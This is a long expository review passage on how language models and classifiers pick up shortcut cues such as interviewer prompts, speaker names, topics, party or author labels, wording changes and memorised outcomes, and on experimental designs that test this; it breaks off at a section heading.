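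These experiments show that a model can detect depression from the prompts alone, but not that a model given both sides of the conversation relies on them. Burdisso and colleagues combined the two versions of each model, labelling someone as depressed only if both versions agreed. This raised the graph network's score to 0.90, the best result from text alone at the time, but Longformer's combined score was 0.79, lower than with Ellie's prompts alone. Combining two separate models is also different from training one model on the whole conversation. A direct test would be to train a model on both speakers, then replace the follow-up questions with neutral prompts while keeping the participants' answers.

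### Mixed results on three datasets

Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, repeated the comparison on DAIC-WOZ and two other datasets. E-DAIC extends DAIC-WOZ with interviews in which Ellie runs automatically. ANDROIDS contains interviews with 116 Italian speakers, 64 of them clinically diagnosed with depression. Its interviewers had instructions to say little. The table gives Longformer's macro-F1.

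| Evaluation data | Participant's words only | Interviewer's words only |
|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS, average of five splits | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development set (35 interviews) | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set (47 interviews) | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| E-DAIC, development set (56 interviews) | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| E-DAIC, test set (56 interviews) | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The graph network scored 3 to 4 points out of 100 higher with the interviewer's words than with the participants' words on the development data of all three datasets. It also did better with the interviewer's words on the DAIC-WOZ test set, scoring 0.62 against 0.59. On the E-DAIC test set, however, it identified depressed participants better from their own words, with an F1 for that class of 0.47 against 0.33.

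Watawana and colleagues conclude that the bias is consistent across datasets and types of model. Their results support a weaker claim, that an interviewer's words can be enough to predict the diagnosis but are not always more useful than the participant's. The test sets give a fairer comparison than the development sets, because the researchers reported whichever configuration of each model did best on the development data. Even the test results are unstable. Longformer's interviewer-only score on the same 35 DAIC-WOZ interviews was 0.84 in the 2024 study and 0.73 in the 2026 one. That difference is larger than most of the gaps between interviewer-only and participant-only scores.

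The interviewer-only version of Longformer scored low on the DAIC-WOZ test set, which shows that the patterns it had learned from Ellie's prompts didn't carry over well to new interviews. The researchers suggest that the low score may also mean that models which represent meaning are less prone to this shortcut. The score doesn't establish this, because that version was given none of the participants' words and so couldn't rely on them instead.

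The score of 0.98 on ANDROIDS is too high to dismiss as noise, but its cause is less clear than in DAIC-WOZ. The graph network focused on questions about family, work and how the participant had spent the last week. Perhaps the interviewers could tell who was a patient and adapted their questions.

Errors in the transcripts may also have contributed. ANDROIDS came without transcripts, so the researchers treated the audio between the participant's turns as the interviewer's and transcribed both with speech recognition software. They prepared E-DAIC in the same way, and in one excerpt the interviewer appears to say "Thanks for watching!" during a conversation about coping with emotions. The software probably invented this during a pause or noise. If depressed participants pause for longer, such errors could put information about their speech into the interviewer's transcript. The software got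 15.3% of the participants' words wrong in E-DAIC, but the researchers had no complete reference transcripts for checking the interviewers' words. Transcribing a sample of the ANDROIDS interviews by hand would show whether these errors matter.

Using only the participants' words would also leave some cues in place. Both studies found that the words participant-only models associate with depression are spread across the whole interview. Watawana and colleagues take this as a sign that the models use genuine linguistic evidence, but participants also mention their diagnoses and therapists, and a model could use those words wherever they appear.

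### Speakers remain recognisable without labels

Deleting the speaker labels is also not enough to hide who is speaking. In *Voices as Handles*, Xu, Zheng and Harwath (2026) removed the labels from 120 dialogues, kept the breaks between turns, and asked GPT-5.6-terra how many people were speaking. It gave the exact number for about 34% of the dialogues and was within one person for 72%. A fixed guess might also do fairly well if most of the dialogues have a similar number of speakers. The researchers also point out that counting speakers is different from knowing who said what.

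They also measured how much speaker labels help a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, answer questions. On one set of questions about meetings, it was right 84.4% of the time with labels and 81.8% without them. The model may have worked out who was speaking without the labels, or most of the questions may not have depended on who was speaking. On another benchmark, removing the labels lowered accuracy on factual questions from 85.1% to 52.2%.

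A model may still use speaker information when it could answer nearly as well without it. Qwen answered 83.7% of the meeting questions correctly when given a numerical representation of each speaker's voice instead of a label. Its accuracy fell to 66.8% when the wrong voices were attached to the relevant turns.

In the debate example, replacing "Ms Okafor" with "SPEAKER 1" would therefore hide her name, but a model might still identify her from her vocabulary, her usual subjects and the way opponents respond to her.

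### Topic as a stand-in for party or social group

A speaker's usual subjects can also reveal their political party. In *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations*, Sulollari, Karan and Roth (2026) trained models on speeches from 1996 to 2018 to predict which of nine parties a speaker belonged to. They put all of each politician's speeches in either the training data or the test data, so a model could not succeed by recognising individuals.

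A simple model based on word counts wrongly assigned a Social Democrat's speech to a right-wing party when it mentioned "immigration", even if the speaker was in favour of immigration. The model had learned which parties talk about the subject, but not their positions on it.

A German version of BERT did better overall than the word-count model. Its F1 was 0.89 against 0.78 for Social Democratic politicians, although the two models were almost equal for the right-wing FPÖ (0.88 and 0.87). Sulollari and colleagues take this overall improvement as evidence that context matters. That is plausible, but a higher score doesn't show that BERT ignored the topic. A better test would compare its predictions for favourable and hostile speeches on immigration.

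BERT was also much less accurate on single speeches than these figures suggest. Its best F1 for any party was 0.64, even after the researchers left out very short speeches. It identified the party of 88.6% of politicians only when the researchers averaged its predictions over all of a politician's speeches and excluded the tenth of politicians with the fewest speeches. Always naming the largest party would be right for about 31% of politicians. Averaging reduces random errors, but it also strengthens any cue that recurs, such as the subject of a committee the politician sits on.

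The researchers use some of the model's errors as evidence about politics. For example, the model misclassified the Social Democrat Ulrike Simma, who had earlier stood for election as a Green. Her earlier candidacy could reasonably explain the error, but this is weak evidence that the model detected her background, because people can often find a plausible explanation once they know about an error. A stronger test would be to predict in advance which politicians the model should misclassify.

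Topics can also affect the advice that models give users. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, took real conversations between people and language models and added a final question, such as what salary to ask for or whether to see a doctor. The users had reported traits such as age, gender and ethnicity, so the researchers could compare the advice that three models gave different groups.

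The differences between groups were small. Where they were statistically significant, the recommended salaries for the two most distant groups differed by $360 on average, while individual conversations could lead to differences of up to $20,000. The researchers also asked a larger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess seven traits from a conversation. It beat the majority baseline only for gender and English proficiency, partly because it chose the most common groups too often.

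The researchers then compared pairs of users who did or didn't share a topic and a social group. The table gives the average difference between the salaries that Gemma, one of the three models, recommended to the two users in each pair.

| | Same group | Different group |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topic | $1,678 | $1,681 |

Two users with the same topic and group still received salaries that differed by $1,494. Changing the topic added at least $173 to that difference, while changing the group added at most $14. Topic mattered much more than group, but neither explains most of the variation. The topic categories were broad, with only 22 plus one for everything else, which may account for some of the difference between users with the same topic.

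In the second dataset, most conversations began with one of 560 prepared prompts, assigned to participants at random. Because the assignment didn't depend on who the user was, it is more likely that the prompts themselves caused the differences in advice. A regression on topic, language and personal traits accounted for 78% of the variation in the salaries that Llama recommended, and the opening prompts were the strongest predictors. Llama tended to recommend higher salaries after prompts about luxury travel and lower salaries after prompts about job searches or tight budgets.

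When users choose their own topics, these effects can produce differences between groups even if the model has no information about who the user is. Younger people, for instance, ask about job searches more often, and those conversations lead to lower salary recommendations. But adding topic to the regressions reduced the estimated influence of group traits by a median of about 14%, so most of it remained.

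Neplenbroek and colleagues also told the models not to base their advice on any characteristics of the user, but this helped only with political questions. The instruction may not have addressed the cause if the models were responding to the topic rather than to a guess about the user.

### Sentiment and political labels

Models that label political texts might also rely on how positively a text treats its subject. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, examined 1,265 news articles that experts at the website AllSides had rated as left, centre or right. Llama 3.3 scored each article's sentiment toward its topics from −1 to +1 and labelled its ideology. GPT-4o-mini also labelled the articles' ideology, before and after extra training on the experts' ratings.

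Chatterjee estimated the effect of sentiment on each set of labels using double machine learning. This method predicts an article's sentiment and its label from the topics it covers, then tests whether the parts that the topics don't explain are related to each other. This removes differences that arise only because some topics are more negative or more common in right-leaning articles.

The extra training raised GPT-4o-mini's macro-F1 from 50 to 72. Afterwards, its labels were significantly related to sentiment in three groups of topics: social issues, foreign affairs and the Trump presidency. The experts' labels and Llama's were not significantly related to sentiment in any group. Chatterjee concludes that the extra training taught GPT-4o-mini a shortcut that the experts don't use.

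However, as in the personality study, finding one result significant and another not is weak evidence that they differ. In foreign affairs, the estimated effects were tiny and almost equal, at −0.013 for the model and −0.014 for the experts on a scale where left is 0, centre is 1 and right is 2. The evidence for a shortcut is stronger for social issues and the Trump presidency, where the model's and the experts' estimates had opposite signs.

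The causal claim in the title also depends on a strong assumption. The analysis controls for an article's topics but not for its arguments or the outlet that published it. An article that defends a policy will usually be more positive about it, and both the model and the experts could be judging the defence rather than the tone. Rewriting articles to change only their tone would separate the two. Chatterjee acknowledges that the sample may have been too small to detect an effect in the experts' labels.

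### Which features go with changed minds

The audience's existing opinions affect who wins a debate, which further complicates prediction. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) used debates from a website whose readers voted on which side was more convincing. GPT-4 agreed with the majority in 60.5% of 833 political debates, about as often as a single voter agreed with the others (60.7%). Random guessing among "pro", "con" and "tie" would be right a third of the time.

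Votes may not depend only on the arguments. On three much-debated issues, a classifier using only voters' personal traits and political positions predicted which side they favoured before the debate with 58% accuracy, while language models reached about 42%. If people tend to find their own side more convincing, some results will be predictable from the audience alone.

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) compared people and models on individual arguments. They used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes their mind. They paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. Eight models then played the role of the original poster and judged each reply separately.

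The models were right for only 54% to 59% of the replies, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer. But they had to predict one person's reaction, and other readers might not have done much better. Some posters may also have changed their minds later in a discussion, in which case the first reply counts as a failure.

The researchers then used logistic regression to relate nine features of the posts and replies to the outcomes. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that a feature is associated with more changed minds, and a ratio below 1 means that it is associated with fewer.

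| Feature | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Reply contains a link | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Reply uses different words from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Reply uses lists or similar formatting | 1.06 (not significant) | 1.05 |
| Reply uses "we" or "our" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |
| Longer original post | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Original post uses "I" or "my" | 0.99 (not significant) | 1.16 |

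People and models differed most clearly in how they responded to new material. Replies that used different words from the post were more successful with people and less successful with models. The odds ratios for formatting are nearly the same for both groups, but only the models' is statistically significant, probably because the regression for models included eight judgements of every reply.

The results for the original posts are misleading for another reason. Every successful reply is paired with an unsuccessful one under the same post, so half of the replies to each post succeeded, and a feature of the post alone can't predict which ones did. The value of 0.99 for "I" and "my" is close to 1 because of how the researchers built the dataset, and doesn't show whether people who write this way are easier to persuade. The models, however, could accept or reject every reply to a post, so their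 judgements could depend on features of the post.

Even for features of the replies, the regression can't establish that a feature changed anyone's mind. Long replies usually contain more arguments, and a person or a model might respond to the arguments rather than the length. Adding other features to the regression helps only if the researchers can measure them, and the strength of an argument is hard to measure. To test length directly, they would have to lengthen a reply without adding arguments and see whether the judgement changed.

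The estimates also depend on the prompt. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, all eight became less likely to answer that a reply had succeeded. The texts were the same, but the influence of most features moved closer to the human values. Such a regression therefore describes how a model behaves under a particular prompt and may not reveal a fixed preference.

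### When identity is fair evidence

A judge's name in a court case differs from a speaker's name in a debate because the judge makes the decision. If two judges would decide the same case differently, the judge's identity is one of the causes of the outcome, and a forecast that leaves it out lacks relevant information.

Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, looked for differences between judges in 18,937 French appeal rulings on whether a child should live with the mother, the father or both. Zambrano trained a separate model on each of the 13 judges with the most rulings, and a general model on rulings by the other judges. Llama 3.3 extracted facts such as the parents' requests and the child's wishes, and the models used three standard statistical methods to make predictions from those facts.

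The judge-specific model did better than the general model on the judge's own rulings for all 13 judges with one method, and for 9 of 13 with each of the other two. The general model had far more training data, so this is some evidence that the judges differ. Zambrano also compares the best judge-specific model's macro-F1 of 92.85, measured on one judge's 63 test rulings, with the general model's 82.63, which comes from a different set of rulings. In a second run of the same method, the general model scored 88.59 on those 63 rulings and the judge-specific model scored 86.54.

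Some of the specialists' advantage may come from siblings being split between the training and test sets. Each child counts as a separate ruling, and there are almost two rulings per case. The test sets contain a fifth of each judge's rulings, which suggests that Zambrano divided the data by ruling rather than by case. If so, a specialist may have trained on one child's ruling and been tested on a sibling's, with nearly the same facts and usually the same outcome. The general model would not have had this advantage on the 13 judges' rulings. Putting all the rulings from a case in the same set would remove the problem.

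Most of the 13 judges sat in a single city, some for only four or five years, so a model trained on one judge could learn the habits of the place or period rather than the judge's own. The patterns were also not always specific to one judge. With one method, models trained on several other judges predicted a Caen judge's rulings better than that judge's own model did. Comparing judges who sat in the same court at the same time and received cases at random would give better evidence of personal differences.

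Random assignment matters because without it, some judges may receive harder cases. Zambrano describes a study by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta of asylum decisions, in which vulnerable claimants were more likely to come before judges who rarely grant asylum. A judge's name then reflects differences between claimants as well as between judges, and a model that uses the name may confuse the two effects.

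Whether a model should use a judge's identity depends on the model's purpose. A lawyer estimating a client's chances on appeal may consider it, but a system that assesses the legal merits of a claim should not. Since 2019, French law has prohibited anyone, including lawyers, from reusing judges' names to analyse or predict their decisions, with penalties of up to five years in prison. Zambrano therefore replaced the names with code words before linking them to any outcomes.

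## Experiments that swap the cue or reverse the content

In court records, a judge's name is hard to separate from the facts of the cases, but experimenters can attach any name to any text. A *crossed design* pairs every version of the cue with every version of the content. The table shows one for a debate in which Ms Okafor, a practised speaker with the stronger case, argues for the motion against a newcomer.

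| | Ms Okafor's name on the speeches for the motion | Her name on the speeches against the motion |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger arguments for the motion | Original: arguments and names both suggest "for" | Names swapped: arguments suggest "for", names "against" |
| Stronger arguments against the motion | Content reversed: arguments suggest "against", names "for" | Both changed: arguments and names both suggest "against" |

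A model that predicts from the arguments and one that predicts from the names give the same answer in the top left and bottom right cells. Their answers differ only in the other two cells, and ordinary data contains few such cases if practised speakers usually argue better.

Masking Ms Okafor's name is less informative, because other cues may still identify her and the placeholder may change the answer. Swapping names leaves no gap in the text but tests only the names. Reversing the content tests more cues, because every cue that survives the edit still points to the old answer, including cues nobody has listed. Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote premises in this way.

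Probabilities give more detail than answers. Suppose a model gives "for" a probability of 0.90 in the original transcript, 0.75 with the names swapped, 0.30 with the arguments reversed and 0.15 with both changes. Reversing the arguments lowers the probability by 0.60 whether or not the names are swapped, and swapping the names lowers it by 0.15 whether or not the arguments are reversed. The model's answer agrees with the arguments in all four versions, so counting changed answers would not reveal the effect of the names.

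### Reversed results in cancer trials

Windisch (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, used reversed content to test three commercial models on 250 randomised trials of cancer treatments. The models had to say whether each trial had met its primary endpoint, the outcome it was mainly designed to measure. 146 trials had, which gives a majority baseline of 58.4%. The table shows accuracy for five versions of the input, including one with only the DOI, a string that identifies a publication.

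| Input | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Title only | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| DOI only | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Title and abstract with the result reversed | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| The same, with the real DOI added | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The researchers changed as little text as possible to reverse each result. They had to edit the results and conclusions of every abstract, but only 13 of the 250 titles. A model that follows the text should give the opposite answer after the reversal, so in the last two rows, that answer counts as right.

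If the 13 edited titles had given away the result and a model had answered "positive" for all the others, it would have been right about 61% of the time. The models did much better than that using the titles, so they must have recognised some trials or used weaker hints, such as the type of treatment.

The DOI results are harder to interpret. With a margin of error of about six percentage points, only GPT-5.2 was clearly above the majority baseline. But the models did not simply give the majority answer, and some wrongly predicted success more often while others wrongly predicted failure more often. The average of their accuracy on successful trials and their accuracy on unsuccessful trials was 63% to 66%, where an uninformative input would give 50%. They may have remembered individual trials. A DOI can also reveal the publisher, the journal and the year, and some journals may publish more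 successful trials than others. Windisch suggests testing invented DOIs with the same publisher and year, which would preserve such patterns but not match any trial the models could remember.

The models gave the new answer for 96% to 99% of the reversed abstracts, even though nearly all of these abstracts had their original titles. A model that relied on the title would have given the old answer for most of them. The models could predict fairly well from a cue alone, but they followed the content when they had it.

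Adding the real DOI to the reversed abstracts lowered accuracy by one percentage point for Gemini and Claude and made no difference for GPT-5.2. Windisch takes this as a sign that identifiers occasionally compete with the text. But one point is only two or three trials, and a model's answers can vary between runs, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

The test was also easy, because most abstracts state the result outright. The edits may even have made the result plainer, since GPT-5.2 scored higher on the reversed abstracts than on the originals, some of which did not make clear which endpoint was primary. The experiment therefore shows that the models can read a stated result, but not that they can weigh evidence. A harder version would change the primary endpoint's figures and delete every sentence that interprets them.

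### The same statement from a different party

Other experiments keep the text and change only its stated source. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, took an earlier experiment on human coders and ran it on four models from OpenAI and Meta. The models were given 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos and labelled each statement's stance on immigration as positive, negative, or neutral/unclear. Each model labelled every statement in five versions, one without a party name and four that attributed it to different parties, as in "We Greens stand for...".

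| Party named | Change in "positive" labels | Change in "negative" labels |
|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | +13.9 points | −10.9 points |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 points | −5.6 points |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 points | +17.2 points |

The changes are relative to the version without a party name. The name of the centre-right People's Party had a small negative effect, significant only in some analyses. The ten human coders in the earlier experiment also rated statements more positively under the Greens' name and more negatively under the Freedom Party's, but the names of the two centrist parties made no detectable difference.

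Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names affected the models more than the people, but the size of the effect depends on the analysis. When they adjusted for differences between statements, naming the Greens raised the chance of a positive label by 45.6 points for the models and 22 points for the people. Without that adjustment, the increase for the models was 13.9 points, as shown in the table. Adjusted estimates of this kind tend to be larger when labels are very consistent, so part of the gap may reflect the models' consistency. The results for the Social Democrats are better evidence of a difference, because the party's name clearly shifted the models' labels but had an estimated effect of zero on the people's labels.

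Whether a model should use the party's name depends on the task, as it does with a judge's name. One of the statements calls for "a modern and objective immigration policy", which is vague, but a reader who knows the party can better guess what policy it wants.

### The same text from a different author

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) varied the stated author's nationality. Four models wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics. The same models then rated their agreement with every statement on a percentage scale, once without a source and once under each of nine attributions, such as "a person from China" or another language model.

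Average ratings were above 90% when the statements had no source. Attributing a statement to a person from China lowered them, most of all on international politics. Ratings on that topic fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek Reasoner (itself a Chinese model), 14.2 for Grok 2, 4.5 for Mistral (not significant) and 2.6 for o3-mini. DeepSeek's drop across all topics was 6.2 points. Attributing the statements to an unnamed language model changed the average ratings by less than one point.

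In one example, DeepSeek rated a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was described as Chinese. Its output included the explanation that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Germani and Spitale suggest that the models lower a statement's rating when it doesn't match the view they associate with its author.

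A model's explanation is weak evidence of how it reached a rating, but the pattern across topics supports the same interpretation. DeepSeek's ratings fell where the statements conflicted with Chinese policy, such as on Taiwan, Ukraine and media freedom, but Germani and Spitale saw no such effect on environmental topics. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public health care also fell, from 95% to 0%, when the author was American.

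A fully crossed experiment would also include statements that match Chinese policy. If the models compare statements with the views expected of the author, attributing these statements to a Chinese author should not lower their ratings and might raise them. The ratings should fall again if the models rate Chinese authors lower whatever the statement says. On the war in Gaza, attribution to a Chinese person raised DeepSeek's agreement, but only by 1.2 points.

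### Source labels and newer models

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, looked for a bias against Chinese authors in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The models graded the writing in four of Popov's unpublished texts on a scale from 0 to 10, under filenames such as "Document_from_Chen" and "Document_from_Sergey". Each model graded each combination of text and filename 152 times. On average, Sonnet and Argon graded the texts about 0.05 points lower under "Chen" than under "Sergey", and Sol's grades showed no difference.

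This is consistent with the earlier result. The texts covered subjects such as junior chess in Wales and an economics exam question, where there is no reason to expect a particular view from someone named Chen. The task was also to grade the writing, not to agree or disagree with it.

The same filename could raise the grade for one text and lower it for another, so averages hide much of the effect. Argon graded a chapter of a popular book 0.35 points lower under "Chen" than under "Sergey", but graded the exam answer 0.24 points higher. Sonnet graded the exam answer 0.75 points higher when the filename credited Claude than when it credited a rival model, but graded the book chapter 0.56 points lower. Averaged over the four texts, Sonnet's grades were 0.10 points lower under its own label than under a rival's. The reported standard error of 0.02 applies only to these four texts. Treating them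 as a sample of possible texts gives a standard error of about 0.30, so the experiment can't show whether Sonnet generally favors its own label. Repeating a prompt many times does not make up for having few texts. Popov later tested 90 texts written by language models and again found effects that depended on the text.

The effect may also depend on how the model receives the filename. Sonnet's average grade for the exam answer rose from 3.56 to 4.25 when the prompt included a filename crediting Claude. In a smaller check with uploaded files, the same label lowered the grade from 4.77 to 4.49.

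Labels had a more consistent effect in a study that varied the stated source independently of the real one. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models wrote nothing themselves, so writing style could not reveal which model had made a selection. They then scored selections from 1 to 7. A label described each selection as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model".

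Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged 4.92 or 4.91, depending on who had really made them, while those labelled as another model's averaged 4.50 or 4.48. All ten models gave higher scores under the "own" label, by about 0.4 points on average. The real source made almost no difference, as expected, because Chae and colleagues had picked pairs of selections that the judge had scored about equally without labels. Popov's filenames named particular models rather than labelling the work as the judge's own, which may be why they produced no consistent self-preference.

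Labels strongly affected judgements of literary style in *The human-authorship halo* (2025), where 14 models judged passages written by each of them. They chose the AI-written text 54.5% of the time when it had no label, 39.9% when the label named the AI that wrote it, and 65.7% when the label credited a human.

### Changes of wording

The grammatical form of a statement can also act as a surface cue. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked four small open models how strongly they agreed with 239 policy statements and with rewritten versions of them. Two kinds of rewrite reversed the meaning, by adding "not" or replacing a word with its opposite, such as "able" with "unable". Four other kinds were meant to preserve the meaning, for example by switching between active and passive voice or replacing "request" with "make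 a request for".

The researchers counted an error when a model changed sides although the meaning had stayed the same, or kept the same side although the meaning had been reversed. Depending on the type of rewrite, error rates ranged from 3.5% to 27.0% for the smallest Gemma model and from 0% to 14.3% for the largest Qwen model. Reversals caused more errors than the other rewrites, so the models had more trouble following a change in content than ignoring a change in form. A model that agrees with both a statement and its negation may have overlooked the "not", or it may tend to agree with whatever it reads.

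The larger model in each family made fewer errors, but it also gave fewer clear answers. Huang and colleagues left out every pair in which either answer was not clearly for or against, so they did not count it as an error when a model moved from agreement to neutrality after a harmless rewrite.

Some of the harmless rewrites may also have changed the meaning slightly. One version reads "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers of events should be able to request", which suggests that they should not be able to request anything else. Of the four types of rewrite meant to preserve the meaning, this one shifted the ratings the most. The phrase "make a request for", which adds no such suggestion, had the smallest effect.

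*Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that changing a politically contested term shifted the stance that models expressed, and sometimes reversed it. Building a political assumption into the question had a larger effect. Contested terms often imply a judgement, so a model that responds to them may be responding partly to content.

### Different cues for the same group

How well a swap works depends on the cue that researchers choose. To test whether a model treats Black and white users differently, they could change the user's name, state the user's race, rewrite the question in African American English or add an earlier conversation. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared all four cues in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 for medical, salary and legal advice, using questions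 where race and gender should not affect the answer.

In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, two cues for race gave significantly opposite results. One cue led to higher salaries or more "yes" answers for Black users, and another led to lower salaries or fewer "yes" answers. Gender cues also conflicted in eight of the nine. About a third of the time, a study using a single cue would have reported a racial difference in the opposite direction from most cues. Most cues could be wrong, so this figure measures disagreement rather than error.

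Tonneau and colleagues also measured how each cue changed the answers compared with a prompt that had no cue. These changes had a correlation of 0.98 when the same cue was used for different groups, compared with an average of 0.66 when different cues were used for the same group. They conclude that how a prompt signals identity matters more than which identity it signals.

Part of this result probably comes from using a prompt with no cue as the baseline. The researchers gave the user's name by adding a line such as "[MEMORY: User name is Tyrone]". Adding a line may change the answers whatever name it contains, which would make the changes for Black and white users look alike. Swapping one name for another removes this problem because both prompts include the line.

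The dialect cue had no equivalent swap. White users' questions kept the original wording, while GPT-5 nano rewrote the questions for Black users. When asked to guess the user's race, OLMo 2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black. Yet dialect changed its average answers by 4% to 8%, more than it changed either of the other models' answers. OLMo 2 was apparently responding to the wording rather than to an inferred identity. This fits Neplenbroek and colleagues' finding that the topic of a conversation affected salary advice more than the user's social group did.

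### Rewriting twice

Rewriting a text to change one feature, such as the dialect of a question or the result of a trial, can unintentionally change others. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) developed a correction for these unintended changes and used it to measure which features of a text affect a reward model's score.

The researchers demonstrated this on film reviews by asking whether a reward model gives different scores to reviews that start with a vowel, which it should not. They added typing errors only to the reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review so that its first letter changed from a vowel to a consonant or the reverse. GPT-4o also corrected the typing errors, although its instructions were to change nothing else. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 when it no longer started with a vowel. Comparing the original with the rewrite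 would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

RATE rewrites the text a second time to restore the original feature, so that the review starts with a vowel again but has no typing errors. This version also scored −5.6. The two estimates of the vowel's effect on this review are

single rewrite: score(original) − score(rewrite) = −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0

double rewrite: score(second rewrite) − score(first rewrite) = −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

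When the researchers added more typing errors, the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

Reber and colleagues proved that the method gives the right answer on average under two conditions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must not depend on the feature under study. GPT-4o corrects typing errors in both directions, so those corrections meet the first condition. Changes in length may not meet it, because making a response longer tends to add arguments and making it shorter tends to remove them, so the two changes would not cancel. RATE found that length affected several reward models much less than a simple comparison of long and short responses suggests, but this smaller estimate may still include the effect of added arguments.

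Researchers could apply the same approach to the cancer study by reversing each abstract's result and then reversing it back, which would produce edited abstracts with the true results. If GPT-5.2 also scored 0.99 on these, its higher score on the reversed abstracts would probably be due to clearer wording.

### Training on two features that always occur together

Researchers can also have a language model write passages for all four combinations of two binary features, instead of editing existing texts. A 2026 experiment used this method to test which of two features a classifier learns when its training data can't distinguish them. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to separate Spanish passages containing computer code from English prose, so either the language or the presence of code was enough to classify every training example correctly. When they tested it on the two missing combinations,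 Spanish prose and English passages with code, it classified them by language.

The researchers repeated this with 663 pairs drawn from 37 features. They found that they could describe each feature by a single number, its *strength*, such that

average log-odds in favour of feature A on the two missing combinations ≈ strength of A − strength of B.

This works like a chess rating, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game. In 92.4% of cases, strengths estimated from the other pairs correctly predicted which feature would win.

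The strongest features included the language a passage was written in and whether digits replaced letters throughout it, while the weakest included whether it was false, harmful or flattering. For example, a model trained on data where emotional passages were false and neutral ones were true learned to detect emotion, and it classified a neutral passage as neutral even when every sentence in it was false.

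No single number explains all the results. Training a model to distinguish confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones produced a classifier for mood, but training it to distinguish confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones produced a classifier for confidence. When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of the training runs produced a model that gave nearly every passage the same label. AI tools carried out much of the project and nobody reviewed the code in detail, so the individual figures need confirmation. The main experiments also used a small model and artificial passages in which the two features always varied together.

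Describing the intended feature in the prompt during training usually moved the model toward it. The researchers also added one of the two missing combinations to the training data, with labels that followed the weaker feature. The model then classified the remaining combination correctly in 69% of cases. It usually failed when the other feature was much stronger, and most failures involved features such as lying.

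## Removing company names in financial forecasts

Windisch's models could sometimes predict a cancer trial's result from its DOI alone, possibly because they had memorized the trial. A company's name can have the same effect. A model trained on text about a bankruptcy may "predict" it from an older document that names the company. Researchers in finance therefore often replace company names with placeholders before they ask a model for a forecast. Finance is a good field for measuring how much accuracy is lost through this masking, because share prices and credit ratings record the outcomes. A model also can't have memorized anything that happened after its *training cutoff*, the date when its training data ends.

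### Look-ahead bias

*Look-ahead bias* is the use of information from after the date of a forecast. It resembles leakage, except that the giveaway is in the model's memory and not in the input. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, define it by splitting an outcome into two parts:

outcome = best forecast possible at the time + surprise.

A forecast that uses only information available at the time can't correlate with the surprise, so a model whose forecasts do correlate with it is using later information.

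To test for this, Sarkar and Vafa looked for events that nobody could have foreseen. They gave Llama 2 the opening of 1,000 earnings calls, in which managers discuss their company's results with investors. The calls were from September to November 2019, and the researchers asked the model to predict each company's risks for 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist yet, appeared in 6.8% of the answers when they instructed the model to use only information up to the date of the call, and in 12.2% without that instruction.

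Sarkar and Vafa also gave the model biographies of the two main candidates in elections to the US House of Representatives. It picked the winner 70% to 80% of the time, even in races decided by two percentage points or less. They assume that such close races are unpredictable beforehand. Their conclusion also requires that the biographies, taken from the website Ballotpedia, contained nothing written after the vote.

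Look-ahead bias can affect tasks that don't look like forecasting. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of judging the tone of a 2007 article about housing. A reader at the time might have called it optimistic, while a model that has learned about the 2008 financial crisis might call it negative.

### Names as a distraction

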